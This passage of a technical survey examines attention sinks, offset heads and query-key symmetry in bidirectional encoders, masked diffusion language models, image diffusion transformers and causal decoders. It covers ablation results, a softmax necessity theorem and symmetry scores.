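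The columns appear at about the same depth as BERT's attention to [SEP], although the input has no special tokens. Heads can evidently concentrate their attention on ordinary parts of the input, as they do with background patches in ViTs. Chen and Asgari regarded the columns as a fault and trained a new model in which layers 6 to 11 could attend only to the nearest 30 frames on each side. On clean speech, its word error rate was 19.2%, down from 23.9%. Restricting layers 2 to 5 instead brought no improvement.

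The gain is weaker evidence against sinks than it looks. With a language model helping to choose the words, the improvement on clean speech shrank to 0.4 points, and errors on harder recordings rose from 24.8% to 27.2%. A local sink could also form within a 61-frame window, and Chen and Asgari did not report whether any did.

They also did not measure the value vectors of the frames under the columns. *Outlier Reduction with Gated Attention for Improved Post-training Quantization* (2024) examined values in the speech recogniser Whisper and found heavy attention to a task token with small values, as a no-op requires. But that token is in Whisper's causal decoder, not its speech encoder.

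### Sinks that move in masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion language models are similar to BERT but much larger, and they generate text. They start with a response of only mask tokens, predict all of them at once, keep the most probable predictions, and repeat until no masks remain. BERT trains with a fixed share of tokens masked, while these models train with anywhere from a few tokens masked to all of them.

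In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) found attention sinks in all three masked diffusion models they studied. LLaDA-8B was trained from scratch, MMaDA-8B builds on LLaDA and also handles images, and Dream-7B was initialized from a trained causal decoder. LLaDA's sinks form on punctuation, whitespace and end-of-text tokens, much as BERT's form on [SEP] and full stops.

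Newlines and mask tokens each account for 37% of LLaDA's sinks. The newline figure is more striking because newlines are far rarer than masks. On average, about half of the response is still masked during generation, so if the prompt is as long as the response, a quarter of all tokens are masks.

In *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that most sinks in LLaDA and Dream are structural tokens, but only about 2% were masks. They averaged the heads of each layer before looking for sinks, whereas Rulli and colleagues examined heads separately, and the two studies used different prompts. Either difference could explain the gap.

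The sinks also change position between steps. In LLaDA they tend to move right as the model fills in the text. In Dream they often start at the rightmost mask and move left, regardless of what the tokens contain. In MMaDA they mostly stay in place. Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, measured the average sink position at every step and found that it varied by orders of magnitude more in LLaDA and Dream than in two causal decoders.

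This movement is not very surprising, because each step turns some masks into words and the model recomputes all its attention on the new input. BERT's sinks also move when the full stops do, and a ViT's sinks differ between images. In a causal decoder, by contrast, early tokens can't attend to later ones, so their vectors stay the same as the text grows. Because the steps of one generation are closely related inputs, counting them as separate tests would exaggerate the evidence.

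Rulli and colleagues attribute Dream's position-based sinks to its causal origin, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the usual sink in a causal decoder is the first token, not the rightmost mask. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two pairs of models before and after conversion from autoregressive to masked diffusion. The converted models kept much of the original computation on tasks that depend mainly on the preceding text, but reorganised it more on tasks with constraints across the whole sequence. Dream is therefore weaker evidence about bidirectional encoders than LLaDA is, and MMaDA adds little further evidence because it descends from LLaDA.

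### Removing the sinks, or supplying one

Rulli and colleagues also found the strongest sinks in each head at one step and blocked attention to them at the next. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the causal decoder Llama-3.1-8B for comparison.

| Model | No sinks blocked | 1 blocked | 5 blocked | 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 76% | 75% | 73% | 55% |
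| Dream-7B | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| MMaDA-8B | 54% | 53% | 54% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, blocking one sink lowered Llama's score from 66% to 0%. The diffusion models' scores did not fall with up to five sinks blocked.

The diffusion models may still use sinks. If one newline is blocked, a head can put its spare attention on another newline, a comma or a mask token. Blocking ten sinks leaves fewer substitutes, which would fit the large losses in LLaDA and MMaDA. Rulli and colleagues suggest that the decoding method also helps, since a model that keeps only its most probable predictions can postpone those disturbed by the missing sink. Llama differs from the diffusion models in both decoding method and direction of attention, so comparing them can't show how much of the robustness comes from two-way attention.

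To compress LLaDA, whose sinks appear dispensable, Myrzakhan and colleagues discounted activations at sink positions when choosing which weights to delete. With half the weights deleted, this raised the average score on eight tests from 52.7 to 53.2 for one pruning method and left it practically unchanged for another. The gain is small, and the experiment removes weights rather than attention to sinks.

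The value vectors give more direct evidence of a no-op. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports average value-vector lengths of 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. If a LLaDA head gives 90% of its attention to a sink whose value vector has the average length, the sink contributes a vector of length 2.12 and the other tokens contribute at most 0.76. The total is at most 38% of an ordinary value vector's length, much like the weak no-op that Bondarenko and colleagues found in a small ViT. The averages could also come from a mix of sinks with near-zero and full-sized value vectors, as in DINOv2-G.

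Zhang and colleagues then trained diffusion models with an extra token that every other token can attend to but that attends only to itself. It can't collect any information about the text. In one version they also fixed its value vector at zero. If $s_{i0}$ is the logit of token *i* towards the extra token, a head's result is then

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij})\, v_j}{\exp(s_{i0}) + \sum_l \exp(s_{il})}$$

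The extra token only enlarges the softmax denominator, so it works like a learned version of Miller's proposal to add 1 to the denominator. In a model with half a billion parameters, accuracy on the easier ARC science questions rose from 44.7% to 55.5% with the ordinary extra token and to 55.7% with the zero-value one. Placing the token at the end instead of the beginning worked about as well, and adding more tokens brought no clear gain.

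A zero vector can't broadcast anything, so having a way to do nothing is enough to produce the improvement. The experiment doesn't show that the original sinks were no-ops, because the researchers trained new models rather than changing the values in existing ones. The benefit was smaller in a model three times the size with more training, where accuracy rose from 65.5% to 68.2%. Gates, which should serve the same purpose, lowered that model's accuracy to 53.0%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gates' new parameters disturbed a network that had started as a causal decoder.

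### Offset and content-driven heads in diffusion models

The clearest evidence that a bidirectional language model can depend on offset heads comes from very small models. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained masked diffusion models and causal decoders that shared an architecture of one to three attention layers and no feed-forward networks. They tested the models on inputs in which a sequence of random tokens appeared twice. To fill in a masked token, a model had to find the matching position in the other copy.

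In each of the six diffusion models whose internals were examined, one first-layer head attends to the previous token and another to the next. Heads in the following layer use this information to find the match and copy the answer. They copy equally well from earlier and later text.

Repetition raised the log-probability of the right token by 3.5 to 3.9 nats in the two-layer models. Removing the previous-token head lowered it by 2.1 to 2.5 nats, and removing the next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 2.1. Removing heads that attend two places away had a smaller effect, 0.4 to 0.7 nats. These losses are much larger than the effect on predictions when Li and colleagues removed a single offset head from a ViT, but the task is artificial and each small model has only one dominant head in each direction.

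The experiment also suggests why masked training favours such heads. Every mask token starts with the same content vector, so the model can identify the missing word only from its neighbours. With only the left side of the mask visible, the diffusion model gained 2.23 nats from repetition, less than the causal model's 3.46. With both sides visible, it gained 4.39. Next-token heads need two-way attention, but they may also need masked training, since the two kinds of model differ in objective as well as in the direction of attention.

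Dai and colleagues looked for content-driven heads in large diffusion models by measuring how often each head attended to the part of a prompt that contained the answer. They found these heads mostly in the middle and later layers. This is roughly consistent with BERT, where the heads that Clark and colleagues matched to grammatical relations and coreference are in layers 4 to 9 of 12, although finding an answer in a passage is a different task from linking a verb to its object.

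### Sinks in image diffusion transformers

Image diffusion transformers start with noise and remove it over many steps, guided by a text prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3, image and text tokens attend to each other in one sequence. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, blocked the token that received the most attention in each head at each step, using the same starting noise with and without the block.

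In the middle layer they studied most closely, the top token received about 9.5% of a head's attention on average. Blocking it changed the images but did not change a standard measure of how well they matched their prompts across 553 prompts. When they blocked the same token in all heads, the visual difference from the original was more than six times as large as when they blocked a random token. Blocking ten or more sinks also lowered a score trained on human preferences more than random blocking did.

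The sinks therefore influence which image the model produces, even though the image still fits the prompt. Wu and Summa changed at most three layers at a time, which is milder than blocking sinks in every layer, as Rulli and colleagues did, so the two sets of results can't be used to directly compare how robust the two kinds of model are. The visual change also doesn't show whether a sink is a no-op or a broadcast, because blocking either kind redirects its attention to other tokens.

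These sinks may also differ in kind from those in a ViT. Wu and Summa recorded 48,000 sinks, of which 47,999 were text tokens, but did not establish whether those tokens were padding or meaningful words. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) reports extreme activations on every image patch, whereas in large ViTs they appear on a few patches, which then draw attention. Image diffusion transformers are further evidence that attention concentrates on a few tokens in bidirectional models, but not that background patches generally become sinks.

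## What causal decoders share, and what two-way attention adds

We can separate the effects of the softmax from those of two-way attention by comparing encoders with causal decoders, which also use a softmax but block attention to later tokens. A head type that also appears in decoders can't depend on attending in both directions.

### What the causal mask allows

A decoder's mask sets the logit of every later token to minus infinity, so the softmax gives those tokens a weight of exactly zero.

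| Head type | Under a causal mask |
|---|---|
| Previous-token head | possible for every token except the first |
| Next-token head | impossible |
| Broad head | an average over the current and earlier tokens |
| Content-driven head | only earlier targets |
| Head that uses a sink | only the first token is visible to all the others |

Previous-token heads form in decoders too. Elhage and colleagues describe one in a two-layer model, where it records which token preceded each token so that a later head can continue a repeated sequence. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) show a more selective head in the first layer of Google's decoder Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. If a decoder read image patches in row order, it could have heads for the patch above and the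 patch to the left, but not for the patch below or to the right.

In content-driven heads, the causal mask allows only the later word of a pair to attend to the earlier one. A coreference head like BERT's 5-4 could work unchanged because it attends to an earlier mention, but the mask would block BERT's determiner head, in which "the" attends to a later noun. A decoder can still connect the two words if the noun attends to "the", but the information then goes to the noun instead of to "the".

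Causal decoders also have broad heads, but these average over only the current token and those before it. Token *i* can attend to only *i* tokens, so its entropy is at most ln *i*, which makes broad heads look narrower than they are. In a text of 128 tokens, a perfectly uniform decoder head has an average entropy of 3.88 nats, compared with 4.85 for a uniform encoder head.

The mask also raises the share of attention the first token receives by chance. If each token divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see, the first token receives all of its own attention, half of the second token's, a third of the third's, and so on. Over 128 tokens this averages 4.2%, more than five times the 0.8% in an encoder. A survey that used the same threshold for both kinds of model would overcount sinks in decoders.

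### Sinks on the first token

Real decoders far exceed this chance level. *Attention Sink in Transformers* reports that the first token receives the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used decoders. It also lists delimiters and words with little meaning as sinks. In Llama 3.1 405B, Barbero and colleagues found that about 80% of heads give the first token an average of at least 30% of their attention.

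*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how the smallest GPT-2 forms its attention sink. The model's queries include a learned bias, a vector that is the same for every token. The match between this bias and the key of token *j* therefore shifts every token's logit towards *j* by the same amount. This amount is unusually large for the first token. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the first position's vector into one with extreme values in a few dimensions, and the key matrices of later layers convert those values into a strong match with the bias.

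They tested this by changing one component at a time. The table shows the average attention that tokens in the second half of 40-token inputs give to the first token. Uniform attention would be 3.4%.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| First token's content vector set to zero | 56.1% |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 1.7% |
| Query bias set to zero | 25.1% |
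| Key matrices ignore the three extreme dimensions | 36.7% |
| Key matrices ignore three random dimensions | 56.3% |

GPT-2's sink therefore depends on the token's position, not its content. Position alone can't identify the sink in BERT, because the first [SEP] comes at different places in different texts. In large ViTs, a few neurons mark the sink, which is a different patch in each image.

Position vectors aren't essential in decoders either. Ran-Milo and colleagues note that sinks also form in decoders without position encoding. The mask alone may be enough to identify the first token, since it is the only token that can't attend to any other. They also point out that each component of GPT-2's circuit is missing from at least one other decoder that has a sink.

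Two-way attention removes the first token's advantage because it makes every token visible to all the others. BERT's shift in attention from [CLS] to [SEP] with depth would be impossible in a decoder, where only the last token can attend to the end of the text. In Dream, the diffusion model converted from a causal decoder, the attention sinks moved away from the first token. However, Dream's training objective changed along with its mask, so two-way attention may not be the only cause.

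### Why sinks point to the softmax

GPT-2, BERT and large ViTs build their sinks in different ways from different kinds of token, but in all three, every row of attention weights must sum to 1. This shared constraint probably explains why they all have sinks, since it would be a strange coincidence if each model's sinks had a separate cause.

Ran-Milo's necessity theorem makes this argument precise for the trigger task described earlier, in which a model outputs an average at one marked position and zero everywhere else. The assumptions are narrow:

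- The model consists of causal attention layers, without feed-forward networks.
- Each token carries a marker that identifies it as the first token, the trigger or an ordinary token.
- All tokens except the first also carry random content.
- The loss is the worst error over all inputs and positions, not the average error.

A one-layer model must then form the sink at every position without a trigger, except on a fraction of inputs that can be made arbitrarily small by lowering the loss.

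The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a model solves the task almost perfectly, but an ordinary token regularly receives a fixed share of the attention at positions where the output should be zero. To keep the output near zero, that token's value vector must also be near zero. The value matrix is the same at every position, so the token's value vector is still near zero when the trigger appears. Now take two inputs that differ only in this token's content. The correct averages differ, but the model's outputs barely do, so it must make a large error on at least one of them. The model must therefore put the attention on a token whose content never affects the correct output, and the first token is the only one available.

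One step of the proof uses the causal mask to isolate a single token's contribution by considering short prefixes, such as the first token and one other. In an encoder, every token attends to the whole input, so contributions from different tokens might cancel out. A proof for BERT would have to rule out this cancellation in some other way.

Ran-Milo notes that the proof works for any attention weights that always sum to at least some positive constant, provided that adding a token never raises another token's weight. The result therefore doesn't depend on the exponential function. The theorem doesn't cover Miller's softmax or ReLU attention, because their weights can sum to almost zero. As predicted, small softmax models trained on the task put nearly all their attention on the first token when there was no trigger, while small ReLU models put almost none there.

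The theorem shows that softmax attention needs a sink for one task, but it doesn't show that language modelling contains such a task. Evidence from large decoders suggests that it does. As described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B could hardly solve any school mathematics problems once Rulli and colleagues blocked a single sink in each head. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, instead removed the heads that attend most to the first token. Removing any one of these heads barely changed the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B or Qwen3-4B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

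These seemingly contradictory results would be expected if most of these heads perform a no-op. Removing such a head changes little because it adds almost nothing, but blocking its sink makes it add unwanted updates.

Pruning sink heads can harm a model, however. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Sok and colleagues lowered Gemma-3-4B's average on eight tests only from 64.8% to 64.1%. But at 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.7 to 20.6. Some of the removed heads must have been useful, perhaps for the minority of tokens that don't attend to the sink.

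### A brake on mixing

A head with nothing to add needs a sink because of the softmax, but this doesn't explain why so many heads would have nothing to add. Barbero and colleagues propose that deep decoders need most of their heads to be inactive most of the time. Every attention layer mixes the token vectors, and after enough layers the vectors can become too similar to distinguish. In their account, sinks slow this loss of distinction.

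They measure mixing by how much a small change to token *i* in the input affects token *j* after the last of *L* layers, and derive an upper bound:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}$$

Each path runs from token *i* to token *j* through one token per layer. The factor $\bar\alpha$ for a step combines the attention weights of all the heads with a contribution from the residual stream, and *C* is an upper limit on how much any layer can amplify its input. The bound doesn't account for how changing a token also changes the attention weights.

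Because the weights multiply along a path, a sink reduces mixing quickly. If the first token takes 80% of the attention in every head, each step between other tokens has a fifth of the weight it would have without the sink. A path with two such steps has 1/25 of the weight, and one with three has 1/125. The bound grows with the number of layers and the length of the text, so larger models and those trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks. Barbero and colleagues report stronger sinks in the larger Llama 3.1 models and, among models they trained themselves, in those trained on longer texts.

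They also changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best". When they deleted the start token from the prompt, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors, and the attention maps became much smoother. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model trained with a start token may malfunction in several ways without one. The apostrophe head gives more direct support, because its value vector is smallest for the first token and largest for the apostrophe, so the head changes most tokens very little.

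None of this depends on one-way attention, and BERT's layers mix tokens too. But a sink is a safer way to limit mixing in a decoder, where the first token can attend only to itself and so never contains information about the rest of the text. Even if its value vector is long, attention to it can only add a constant.

In an encoder, a sink can attend to every token. A change to one word could reach the sink in one layer and spread to every other token in the next, so the sink would speed up mixing. An encoder can avoid this by giving the sink a tiny value vector or by keeping it from attending to other tokens. BERT appears to do both with [SEP]. It has to learn this isolation because it lacks the causal mask that stops a decoder's first token from attending to later ones.

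### Query-key symmetry

Sinks therefore form with or without two-way attention. Saponati and colleagues compared the weights of encoders and decoders and found a trait that is more likely to depend on two-way attention. As with single heads, the logit before scaling is $x_i M x_j^\top$, but here *M* is the sum of the combined query-key matrices of all the heads in a layer. If *M* is symmetric, two tokens get the same logit whichever of them is attending.

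Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign when rows and columns swap places. The symmetry score compares their sizes, where the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries:

$$S = \frac{\lVert M_+ \rVert^2 - \lVert M_- \rVert^2}{\lVert M \rVert^2} \qquad M_\pm = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(M \pm M^\top\right)$$

The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for an antisymmetric one, and about 0 for a large random one. A matrix whose only nonzero entry is off the diagonal, which makes one feature attend to another but not the reverse, also scores 0.

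| Model | Kind | Median score across layers |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | text encoder | 0.72 |
| BERT-base | text encoder | 0.51 |
| RoBERTa-base | text encoder | 0.49 |
| BERT-large | text encoder | 0.44 |
| ModernBERT-base | text encoder | 0.18 |
| BEiT-base | image encoder | 0.39 to 0.40 |
| BEiT-large | image encoder | 0.26 to 0.33 |
| Llama 2 13B | decoder | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | decoder | 0.15 |
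| Llama 3 8B | decoder | 0.00 |

The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of 2, which contradicts its statement that the score runs from −1 to 1. If the published values include this factor, they should all be halved, which wouldn't change the order of the models. A score of 0.51 means that the symmetric part accounts for about 75% of the squared size of BERT-base's typical layer matrix, or about 63% if the score should be halved.

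Saponati and colleagues base their explanation on how training changes *M*. When token *j* helps to predict token *i*, the update to *M* includes a multiple of $x_i^\top x_j$. When *i* helps to predict *j*, the update includes a multiple of $x_j^\top x_i$, which is the same matrix transposed. If the two tokens are about equally useful for predicting each other, the multiples are similar, so their sum is nearly symmetric. In a decoder, only the earlier token can help to predict the later one, so the second update never occurs.

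This argument covers only part of BERT's training. BERT predicts only the masked tokens, so a pair of tokens produces both updates only when both are masked. For masking rates of 15 to 30%, Saponati and colleagues estimate that about 25% of updates are symmetric on average. The derivation also omits the softmax and includes only the predicted token's attention, although in lower layers every token's attention affects the prediction.

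The experiments are more convincing than the derivation. The same 12-layer architecture was trained as an encoder and as a decoder on each of three text collections. Symmetry scores started near zero and rose higher in the encoders on all three. Differences in data or size therefore can't explain the gap, but the attention mask and the training objective changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

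A label-trained ViT could help show whether symmetry comes from two-way attention itself or from mutual prediction, because it has two-way attention but never predicts one token from another. A high symmetry score would suggest two-way attention is the source, while a low score would suggest mutual prediction is. Saponati and colleagues plot vision and audio models and report the same difference between encoders and decoders, but BEiT, the only image model for which they give numbers, learns by filling in masked patches. The Institute of Neuroinformatics' *Project Proposal* for a follow-up, which lists Saponati as a contact, acknowledges that the original paper only touched on vision models.

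### Next-token heads in a symmetric layer

Most head types can work with symmetric logits. A soft local head treats both sides alike, and a head that matches similar patches has no preferred direction. A sink can work too: if every word has a high logit towards [SEP], symmetry gives [SEP] equally high logits towards every word, but [SEP] can still attend mainly to itself. In a 128-token text with two [SEP]s, each [SEP] gives the pair 90% of its attention if its logit towards each of them is about 6 higher than its logit towards each word.

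Next-token heads are the exception. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the next token and 0.05 to the previous one. The logits must then differ by ln(0.9/0.05), or about 2.89. If they are also symmetric, the logit from token *i* back to token *i* − 1 equals the logit from *i* − 1 forward to *i*, so

$$s_{i,i+1} - s_{i-1,i} = s_{i,i+1} - s_{i,i-1} \approx 2.89$$

Each neighbouring pair must therefore have a logit 2.89 higher than the pair before it. In a text of 128 tokens, 126 tokens have neighbours on both sides, so the logits must climb by about 364 from the first pair to the last. Even for a head that gives 0.5 of its attention to the next token and 0.25 to the previous one, they would have to climb by 87. BERT's query biases can help by raising the logits of later tokens for every attending token, but the bias term would still have to rise by more than 180 across the text.

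The required climb is smaller for an image. A column in ViT-B/16 has only 14 patches, and 12 of them have patches both above and below, so a patch-below head would need a climb of about 35, which is large but not absurd. In BERT, a sharp next-token head must have a substantial antisymmetric part.

A layer that contains such a head can still score well, because the score describes the sum of the layer's heads. Suppose 11 of a layer's 12 heads have symmetric matrices and one has a purely one-way matrix. If the matrices are of equal size and don't overlap, the layer scores 11/12, or 0.92. Heads that point in opposite directions can also cancel out each other's asymmetry. The ideal matrix for a previous-token head is the transpose of the one for a next-token head, so their sum is symmetric. BERT's second layer has heads of both kinds, and the ViT that Li and colleagues studied has heads for all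 four directions in its second and third layers.

A single offset head doesn't need a score as low as 0 either. In the earlier example with position vectors on a circle, the query matrix turns each vector by the angle ω between neighbouring tokens. The symmetry score of that head is cos 2ω. With *a* for the logit at a perfect match, the next token's logit exceeds the previous token's by

$$a\,(1 - \cos 2\omega) = a\,(1 - S)$$

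At BERT-base's median score of 0.51, an *a* of 5.9 is enough to give the next token 18 times as much attention as the previous one. As the score approaches 1, the required logit grows without limit.

The training experiments fit this account. Saponati and colleagues also trained encoders with identical initial query and key matrices, which make *M* perfectly symmetric. The 12-layer model reached a lower final loss on two of the three text collections. They later found the same for a 24-layer model, where symmetric initialization lowered the final loss from 0.209 to 0.189. But the matrices lost some of their symmetry during training, so encoders evidently learn some one-way matching even when they start with none. In the ordinary encoders, early layers ended up less symmetric than late ones, and BERT's offset heads are mostly in the first half of the network. A more direct test would compute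 the symmetry score for each head. The nine offset heads in BERT-base should score lower than other heads in the same layers.

That test would not work for models with rotary positions. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, notes that rotary encoding lets positions affect attention scores without being present in the residual stream. A rotary offset head can rely on one constant feature that every token shares, as in the earlier derivation. This feature contributes a single diagonal entry to *M*, and that entry is symmetric no matter how one-sided the head's attention is. ModernBERT uses rotary positions, so offset heads of this kind can't explain its low score of 0.18.
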